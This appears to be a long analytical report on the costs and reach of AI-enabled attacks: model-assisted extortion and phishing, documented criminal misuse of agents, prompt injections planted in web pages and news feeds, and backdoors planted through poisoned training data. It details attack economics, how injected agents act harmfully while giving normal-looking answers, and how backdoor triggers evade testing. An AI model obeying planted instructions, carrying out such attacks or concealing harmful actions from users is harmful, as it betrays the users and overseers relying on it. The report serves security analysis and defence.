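Suppose a successful blackmail attempt nets $500. By Herley's threshold, C/(G + C), an attacker who pays a person $67 to read each mailbox profits only if more than 12% of the owners have a usable secret and pay to protect it. If a model reads each mailbox for $5, the threshold falls to about 1%, and at 50 cents it would be 0.1%. Attacks once reserved for rich targets could then be profitable against ordinary people.

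The Enron search found one affair in 150 mailboxes, or 0.7%. At $5 per mailbox, finding it would cost $750, more than the $500 the attacker would get from it. At $1 per mailbox, finding it would cost $150, and the attack would be profitable if the victim paid.

The researchers had not asked Claude to look for secrets, and the yield could be much higher on a personal computer than in work email. In a later essay quoted by Willison (2025), Carlini argues that nearly everyone has something on their computer that an attacker could use for blackmail. If so, the yield depends mainly on how many people can and will pay.

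An attacker could get much less from the wrong files. Researchers searched a million random images from the web for sensitive financial information, at about a cent each, and found 12 real examples. Each one therefore cost more than $800 to find.

The attacker still pays for each mailbox, so tailored extortion does not become scalable in Herley's sense. Even at 40 cents, reading a mailbox costs about 50,000 times as much as sending one spam message in Herley's example. But the attacker pays only to read the files of people whose computers or accounts are already compromised, whereas a spammer pays for every message, including the ones nobody opens.

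Getting a model to cooperate adds little to the bill, because the attacker can reuse one cheap jailbreak for every mailbox.

### The cost of AI-written phishing

Models can also make it easier to break in. Carlini and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models may already match human experts at writing phishing emails aimed at a particular person.

Suppose a model uses 20,000 tokens to research someone and write the email. At Heelan's rate, this costs 2 cents. If the email fools 72% of recipients, as the tailored emails did in the experiment Herley cites, the attacker pays about 3 cents for each person fooled. If a person on the minimum wage spent an hour on each email, the cost would be about $10. The token count is invented, and the 72% comes from emails that no language model wrote, but the model would still be cheaper if both figures were far off.

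Two cents is still a thousand times the $0.00002 that Herley's spammer could afford to spend personalising a message. AI-written phishing therefore suits attackers who expect to earn more per recipient than that spammer did.

### What criminals have done since

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to extort organisations. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped the criminal break in, and sorted the stolen data.

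Claude also tailored the extortion to each victim, using their financial records to work out a suitable ransom and writing notes that cited their budget, number of employees and legal obligations. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

This is close to what Carlini and colleagues predicted, except that the victims were organisations. Claude's plans for making money did include extorting individuals whose details were in the stolen data, but in Anthropic's simulated example of such a plan, the suggested targets are an organisation's major donors. Cheap tailoring makes it profitable to extort poorer victims, but a criminal with limited time still does better to start with the rich ones.

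Later campaigns affected more organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One of them used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attack affected so many organisations largely because breaking into the provider gave access to all of these customers' data.

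Another case in the same report is better evidence that tailoring an attack takes little effort. A Russian-speaking criminal found one way to attack AI companies and tried it on about thirty of them in four days, adapting it slightly to each. A lone political activist, who was not after money, got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Google's threat researchers found a similar pace in a case described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A criminal's AI agents planned, built and ran a campaign that compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

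How much of an attack the AI carries out varies. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, agents did 80% to 90% of the work, according to MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade-press article. The attackers targeted about 30 companies and got into a few, and people stepped in at four to six decision points per attempt. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack with no human directing it (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). But people still did part of the work in an attack on European schools that Baciu described in November 2026 in *3AM Hits European Schools*.

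These are the striking cases, and Anthropic says its own are not typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. Most were still using AI to prepare attacks rather than to run them. This may be changing, since the share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain part of the rise.

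Criminals do not always pay for the computing either. The ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using one victim's stolen access key to attack others, and the activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. The marginal cost of a model's work was close to zero for them. But black-market prices for stolen access more than doubled in 2026, according to Google figures in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

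### What still costs effort for each victim

Anthropic concludes that AI lowers an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". It also finds that people still choose the targets and turn the stolen data into money.

That business limits how far extortion can spread. Let r be the cost of reading one victim's files, q the share of victims who pay, and k the cost of collecting from each of them, which includes negotiating, laundering the money and avoiding arrest. Then

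cost per paying victim = r/q + k

Suppose 1% of victims pay and collecting each payment takes $100 of effort. If reading a mailbox costs $5, the attacker spends $600 per paying victim. That falls to $150 at 50 cents a mailbox and $105 at 5 cents. Once reading is this cheap, better or cheaper models hardly help the attacker unless they also take over the collecting.

Language models could take over some of this work, such as the correspondence with victims. Payment in Bitcoin, which the criminal in the 2025 case demanded, avoids the reversible bank transfers that limit the password thieves Herley describes. But many ordinary people would need help to buy Bitcoin, and the attacker still has to turn it into cash without being identified. Each extra victim also adds to the risk that someone goes to the police.

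An attacker who tries to take the money directly faces other obstacles. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, Claude went through all the steps of a $500 transfer on a bank's website, using about $3 in tokens. In a real theft, the bank would have asked the customer to confirm the new recipient on a second device or through a similar check.

Researchers also disagree about how much mistakes hurt an attacker. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a model gets 10% of its attempts wrong, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. Heelan points out that this does not hold inside a live network, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the whole operation. An agent can't rehearse a break-in the way it can repeatedly test an exploit on its own machine.

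Lohn shows how much detection can help, even against attackers who learn from every failure. In one example, a target has 15 layers of defence, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is then below 5%. A large company might manage a defence like this, but a private person with one password and no one watching the logs cannot, and these are the people cheap tailoring newly puts at risk.

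| Figure | Enron experiment | Extortion campaign of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Unknown; break-in not included | Unknown |
| Marginal cost | 40 to 67 cents per mailbox for passwords; $20 or more for personal secrets | Unknown |
| Number exposed | 150 mailboxes | Unknown; the agent scanned thousands of remote-access points |
| Number known to be harmed | None, since this was a test | Up to 17 or more organisations; payments unknown |
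| Time until repair | Does not apply | Unknown; Anthropic banned the accounts, but each victim had to repair its own systems |

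## Instructions planted in web pages and news feeds

Someone who plants an instruction in a web page pays only once, because each agent that visits the page reads the text at its own user's expense. The marginal cost is therefore close to zero, as it is for spam, whereas an extortionist who has a model read stolen mailboxes pays for every mailbox. The number of victims depends on how many agents read the page, how many follow the instruction, and what those agents can do for the attacker.

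### What is already on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how common planted instructions are in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They used a program to search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials and news articles about the attack. They found further cases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

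Few of these injections look like the work of criminals. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job postings, and 2% were in comments and other posts by visitors. Most were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, keep it away from personal or copyrighted material, or expose it as a bot.

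| Purpose (an injection can have several) | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of the injected text is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Copying is easy for attackers, but it also helps defenders, because a filter that recognised those 54 templates would catch nearly all the injections the study found.

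About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as page headers, comments in the code and metadata. Others were in the visible part of the page but hidden, for instance by making the text the same colour as the background. Altogether, human visitors could not see 87% of the injections.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow such text by giving 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats, and asking them to summarise each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was hidden, so it looks like any other sentence. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for pages with their code intact, and 0.2% for the complete server response. The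 last figure is low partly because about a quarter of those runs failed on the long inputs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

Google's threat researchers also searched Common Crawl and published their results in April 2026. They looked for well-known injection phrases in monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude. Hardly anyone seemed to be using the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, an article in the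 trade publication Help Net Security, reported that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such attacks the same week.

Malicious injections in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would double about every seven and a half months. Google does not report the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

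### From an infected page to a loss

These figures allow a rough estimate of the danger to an agent that reads pages at random:

expected losses = pages read × share with an injection × share obeyed × share that do damage

In Common Crawl, 9,676 of the 1.2 billion URLs contained an injection, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, agents reading a billion pages would encounter about 8,000 injections. If they obeyed 1.6% of them, they would follow about 130. Only about 1% of the injections tried to steal data or run harmful commands, so the agents would obey one or two of that kind. Even these would cause a loss only if the agent had access to something valuable or permission to run the command.

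Each of these inputs could be far from the true value. The compliance rate comes from summarization tasks, and an agent with tools might comply more often or less often. The share of infected pages is a lower bound, since the search missed injections in images, in unfamiliar wording, behind logins, and on sites that show the instruction only to AI agents.

Even with perfect inputs, the estimate would describe the average page, and an attacker can choose a better one. Suppose an attacker posts an instruction on a page that agents read 100,000 times, and the instruction works 5% of the time and always does damage when it works. That page would produce 5,000 victims. The attacker has raised every factor in the formula by choosing a busy page, testing the wording and asking for something harmful.

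An attacker can plant instructions on a busy page without owning it, because many popular sites let strangers post comments, reviews or listings. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones. Few visitor posts contained injections, but those that did were spread over 81 of the 285 affected hosts. Estimating the real danger would require knowing how many agents read each page, which neither scan measured.

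Planted text can also stay in place for a long time. Of the infected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Site operators have no reason to remove text they put there themselves. Some injections disappear when a job listing expires or someone edits the page. By January 2026, about a third of those in the main body of pages were gone.

### One news feed, many trading agents

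Some sources are designed to be read by many AI agents. Several brokers, including Robinhood, now let customers connect AI agents that trade on their behalf, and these agents may all follow the same news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines how a single false post could affect them.

The main test agent, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, received market data and news about a stock and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only post text in public. The experiments, published in October 2026, used simulated trading and covered about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks.

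The most effective posts contained no instructions. False news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two short reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. False news is not strictly prompt injection, because the agent treats the post as information, as it is supposed to. But it does the same harm, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss it.

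The agent responded to the style of a report more than to its content. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim was the same. Mixing the false reports with up to 240 ordinary headlines made no difference.

An attacker can write such a post with a language model for less than a cent, publish it for practically nothing, and reach each additional agent at no extra cost. In the simulation, a successful post led an agent to place orders worth about $16,000, or 80% of the $20,000 it could spend. If 1,000 such agents acted on the same post, they would place about $16 million in orders.

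The attacker could decide whether the agents bought or sold, though, but not whether they made money. A single false report changed the value of the account by an average of only $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad, which is small compared with ordinary price movements. In a simulated two-month campaign of false reports about six stocks, accounts that received false good news ended up $1,309 better off on average than they would have been without it, because prices happened to rise. Accounts that received false bad news ended up $309 worse off.

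The attacker earns nothing from the post alone. To profit, they would have to trade ahead of the agents, which takes capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena put the possible gain at very roughly $10 per agent. That isn't worth the trouble for ten agents, but ten thousand would bring in about $100,000.

A report about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, so the attacker has to write a new post for each company. This is a small obstacle, because each post costs less than a cent.

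### Why agents fail together

Agents that follow the same feed see a false report at about the same time, and agents built on the same model tend to react to it in the same way. When Wang and Saxena ran their agent 150 times on unaltered news, it always repeated its original decision for each stock. The two strongest false reports worked in all ten repetitions for every stock. A thousand customers with identical agents and holdings would therefore probably have made the same mistake.

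An injection's average success rate doesn't show how likely it is to compromise many agents at once. Suppose an injection has a 1% chance of working on any one agent and 10,000 agents read it. If they fail independently, about 100 will obey, and almost always between 70 and 130. If they all run the same model in the same way, they will tend to obey or resist as a group. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 obey and a 99% chance that none do.

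The average is 100 victims in both cases, but in the second case the attacker can do far better. An attacker who tested different wordings on a private copy of the agent would find one that works after about 100 attempts and could publish only that one, which all 10,000 agents would obey. If the agents failed independently, success on the private copy would not predict success on the others.

Simultaneous failures can also increase the harm per victim. In a market, many orders placed within a few seconds move the price further than the same orders spread over a day. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in market value.

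Wang and Saxena argue that trading agents make such an event more likely. Human traders disagree about the news, so some buy while others sell, whereas agents that share a few models could all trade in the same direction. The experiment did not test this, because it used past prices that did not react to the agent's orders. Nobody has published how many agents follow any one feed.

Some of the results also suggest that real agents would react less uniformly, because customers differ in their holdings and appetite for risk. Cautious settings reduced the attacks' success rate from 70% to 28%. The attacks had no effect on agents that already owned the stock, because they were going to sell it anyway.

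### Whether one text works on several models

If users run different models, an attacker's reach depends on whether the same text works on more than one of them. False news seems to work across models. Wang and Saxena placed their 12 most effective false reports among ordinary headlines and gave them to four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The reports changed between 46% and 72% of the decisions, depending on the model. In a slightly different test, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as the older GPT-4o.

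The best evidence on planted instructions comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

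The organisers then tried successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models transferred to others at rates of 44% to 81%, but attacks that had worked on weak models rarely succeeded on stronger ones. For example, the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba but failed on every closed model.

An attacker who plants instructions in web pages or news feeds has a reason to start with the most robust model. Unlike a jailbreaker, who can pick the weakest capable model, this attacker has to target whatever models the victims use and may not know which ones they are. Text that beats the most robust model is harder to find, but it will also work on many of the others.

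The competition's results probably overstate how well injections transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks may have been suited to several models from the start. Participants could also see the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers rarely can.

An attacker whose text fails against other models may still be able to reuse the tool that wrote it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to write injections against one leading model. The trained model also succeeded against models not used in its training.

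All of these results will become outdated as developers release new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from one of the developers in a later contest, reports that Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026.

### How much a defence raises the price

Developers can make a working injection harder to find by training a model to ignore planted instructions, and *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder.

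Their method, published in October 2026, starts from a simple description of the ideal model. If a document contains an injection, the model should respond as if the injection were not there:

ideal response to the document with the injection = undefended model's response to the clean document

The right-hand side is easy to obtain during training, because the researchers add the injections to clean documents themselves. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, discouraged large departures from the undefended model's response to the document with the injection. This was meant to keep the model useful, but it also preserved some of the behaviour that the training was supposed to remove. SecPO uses the clean document as the reference instead. It also trains on stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts.

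The researchers tested the result by running an automated attack on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of office and travel tasks for agents. For each task, a language model proposed injections, built on the most promising ones, and had up to 800 attempts to make the agent carry out a harmful action.

| Target | Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Mean cost of a successful search | Estimated cost per success, including failed searches |
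|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | $8.64 | $340 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | $2.68 | $6 |

SecPO raised the mean cost of a successful search from $5.92 under the earlier defence to $34.90, about sixfold. A few expensive searches pull this mean up, and the median rose from $2.56 to $13.20. The SecPO figures are based on only seven successes.

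The published costs leave out failed searches, which an attacker also has to pay for. Against SecPO, 73 searches failed. The last column of the table adds the cost of failed searches, assuming each one used all 800 attempts at the average price per attempt of the successful searches. For SecPO, an attempt cost about 15 cents, so a failed search would cost about $123. On this estimate, the new defence raised the price of a success about seventyfold. An attacker who gave up sooner on difficult tasks would pay less.

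The price also depends on the attacker's tools. Chen and colleagues have released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 tasks, even if every search fails. If this version also succeeded on seven tasks, each success would cost less than $29, including the cost of failed attempts.

These amounts matter a great deal to an attacker who needs a new injection for every victim, because at $1,300 each, only rich victims would be worth attacking. But if one injection works on 10,000 agents, $1,300 comes to 13 cents per victim, and $34.90 comes to about a third of a cent.

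The lower success rate may therefore protect people better than the higher price. On 73 of the 80 tasks, the search found no working injection in 800 attempts, which left an attacker nothing to reuse. The study also does not establish that the seven successes would work on anyone else. The attack tailored each one to a specific user request and attacker goal, but someone who plants text on a public page does not know what users have asked the visiting agents to do. Writing one text that works on all the requests gets harder as the requests become more varied.

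Like the attack, the defence mostly requires one-time work. Once the researchers had generated their training examples, preparing the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took seven hours on eight graphics processors, and everyone who uses that version benefits. The model also remained useful, completing 91% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

Wang and Saxena's false news would probably get past this kind of training, since it contains no instruction for the model to ignore. In their tests, a design with five agents reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. Three agents examined the stock from different angles, a fourth combined their views and a fifth made the trade. Letting agents debate the news hardly helped, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false report.

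### Why the victims are hard to count

Neither scan of the web looked for victims, and the experiments used simulated tasks and accounts. At least one injection has done real damage. It was placed in the title of a bug report and hijacked a coding agent, which led to an unauthorised release of the programming tool Cline in February 2026. It is unknown how many other injections have caused damage.

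One reason is that a successful injection may leave no sign the user would notice. The agents in Gray Swan's competition carried out the harmful action and then gave a normal-looking answer. Chen and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks on their defended model in a second set of tasks, and in 75 of them the agent also completed the user's task. A user who gets the expected result is unlikely to check a long record of the agent's actions.

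Another possibility is that there have been few victims so far. Google points out that attackers weigh the resources an attack requires against its benefits, and that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

| Figure | Injections on public web pages | False news for trading agents |
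|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Unknown for real cases; $0.88 to $34.90 on average for a successful search in tests, failed searches not included | Less than 1 cent per post, with a new post for each stock |
| Marginal cost | Close to zero for each further agent that reads the page | $0 |
| Number exposed | Unknown; about 1 in 124,000 URLs contained an injection | Unknown |
| Number known to be harmed | Unknown; the scans counted injections, not victims | None, since this was a simulation |
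| Time until repair | Often more than a year | Does not apply |

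## Poisoned training data

An instruction planted on a web page affects only the agents that read the page. If a developer collects the page as training data, the text can change the model itself and may then affect people whose agents never visit the page. But the attacker has to wait until the developer trains and releases the model, and usually can't tell whether the developer kept the page.

### How a document becomes a backdoor

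A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large amount of text. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that text more likely. Anyone whose writing is in the data therefore has a small influence on the model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this influence to plant a backdoor. Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that sees enough of these documents learns to write gibberish after the trigger. The phrase is rare in other text, so the rest of the training data does little to undo this, and the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure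 it without further training.

Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, since clean text might dilute a smaller amount until it had no effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, set the share at 0.1%. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. At 0.1%, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

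### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text each model wrote after it. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

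The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest model when it was trained on its standard amount of data.

The smallest attack, which used 100 poisoned documents, may have failed because it stopped just short of the number needed. The training curves that Anthropic published with the study show that the backdoor appeared abruptly in the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

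It is less clear why larger models didn't need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by extra clean data. But dilution seems to matter little, since halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller model sizes did not change the result.

The pattern also held for another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

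They found the same in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers teach a trained model how to respond to users. Here the backdoor was more dangerous because it made the model comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples across that range. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. Both experiments assume that the attacker can access the fine-tuning data, which is usually harder than posting on the web. An attacker might gain access through the outside contractors who write some of the data.

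### What it costs to place the poison

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known estimate of what it costs to poison an image dataset. LAION-400M is a list of 408 million image links with captions, and its users download the images from the original websites. Some of those sites' addresses have since expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images behind the old links. The paper estimates that control of 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,800 images, would cost about $60 a year, or 0.15 cents per image.

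A useful attack would cost more than this average suggests, because the buyer controls the images but not the captions. In a simulated attack, the researchers chose images with suitable captions from addresses that would have cost $1,000 in total. With 1,000 poisoned images, they got a model to misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The researchers bought a few of the addresses, served no images from them, and counted the incoming requests. People downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month. Each of them would have received whatever images an attacker chose to serve, at no extra cost to the attacker.

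After Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, six adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded image with a digital fingerprint of the original. Three datasets released after the paper had no such fingerprints. The checks also reject images with harmless changes, since websites often resize or compress them. By April 2022, about 175 million of LAION-400M's images had changed noticeably, and a strict check would discard all of them, more than 40% of the dataset.

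This method doesn't work on archives such as Common Crawl, which store the text of the pages themselves. An attacker has to get the poison onto a page before the archive copies it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections:

chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments extracted × share of pages that pass the filters

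They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Standard text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters of a well-known open dataset. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section and an automated program could skip them, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

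Graf and colleagues give no price, but at a hypothetical one cent per page, 190,000 attempts would cost $1,900. The true cost is probably higher, because they inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, so the estimate leaves out moderators and may miss some of the sites' defences against bots. The comments were also short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

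Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer.

Poisoning a model that somebody else has already trained is easier. The security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear did this to an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). But this changes only the attacker's copy, which the attacker must then persuade people to install, as with any tampered package.

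### How the trigger determines the reach

Once a model has learned a backdoor, everyone who uses the model is exposed at no further cost to the attacker. So are the users of its derivatives, the versions that other companies fine-tune for their own products, unless the fine-tuning removes the backdoor. The number of people it compromises is much smaller:

number compromised = users × share who encounter the trigger × share of those on whom the backdoor works

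Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in 10,000 of them encounters the trigger, and the backdoor works half the time. The backdoor then compromises 5,000 people. If the poisoning cost $10,000, the attacker paid $2 per victim.

If only the attacker knows the trigger, the middle factor is zero until the attacker uses it. An attacker who types it into their own chat has, in effect, a private jailbreak. To reach other users, the attacker has to place the trigger where those users' agents will read it, such as on a web page. The attack then has the same reach as an ordinary prompt injection, though it may succeed more often.

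An attacker does not need to deliver a backdoor trigger that ordinary users supply themselves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of trigger with one the attacker must deliver, using agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger needing delivery was a string of unusual characters. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might have on their machine. The agent had 32 tries at each request, and the attack counted as a success if at least one try ran the malicious command. With the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% of those with the unusual characters.

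The file path also determines who is harmed. The attack would mostly affect people who work at or with one company, and everyone else could use the same model for years without harm. Paths the agent had not seen before worked as well as those in the poisoned documents.

Poisoned data affects the most users when it needs no special trigger. Zhang and colleagues also tried to change what a model says about a topic, which can affect anyone who asks about it. For example, an attacker might make a model favour one company's products. Each user would usually lose little, but the attack could affect very many users.

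However, wide reach makes a backdoor easier to discover. A trigger that appears in one of every 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 ordinary test requests. If the backdoor does something conspicuous, the testers may notice it. Users would also encounter it every day after release. A trigger that is a secret string of characters might never appear in testing, but the backdoor harms nobody until the attacker delivers that string.

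### Whether 250 documents would compromise a deployed model

Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, and did not check whether backdoors planted in the main training stage would survive realistic safety training. Their results therefore do not show that 250 documents could make a commercial model do something harmful. Work published in 2026 has addressed some of these gaps.

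Training a model to take harmful actions seems to require much more poison than training it to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% result by poisoning about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens. When they cut the number to 2,500 for the trigger made of unusual characters, the agent ran the malicious command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the figures for small amounts of poison are very uncertain. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, placing 500,000 documents would take about 370 million attempts. At one cent each, those attempts would cost $3.7 million, and somebody would probably notice them.

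An attacker might need fewer documents for a larger model. With the same data and amount of poison, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack with the file path rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. They expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this. They used the same dataset for every model, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for harmful actions.

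The evidence on whether later training removes poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through the usual later stages with clean data: example conversations, human preferences and practice on computer tasks. The file-path backdoor survived almost unchanged, at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened poison that favoured one brand over another. Before fine-tuning, their largest model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3, and larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

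The two studies' results may differ because one tested a general bias and the other a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning includes many questions and opinions, which may correct a general bias, but it is unlikely to include the exact situation that triggers a backdoor. The models in Graf and colleagues' study were also smaller, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Neither study tested the intermediate stage in which many developers now train on especially high-quality data.

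Filters can stop crude poison, such as a page full of random tokens, because it is easy to recognise. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do, also removed this kind of poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes such rewriting as a defence. But about two-thirds of the false claims in Graf and colleagues' test survived rewriting, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

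Poisoned text that teaches a model harmful actions can also look like normal writing. In Hu and colleagues' tests, documents that described the unwanted behaviour in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations, which are easier to filter out. A filter that searches for a particular trigger may find nothing. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) taught a model a secret response by poisoning less than 0.005% of its training tokens, although the secret never appeared in the text.

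Together, these results make it plausible that an outsider could plant a harmful backdoor in a commercial model, but they don't show that 250 documents would be enough. That figure is for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, tested in models much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Whether anyone has done it

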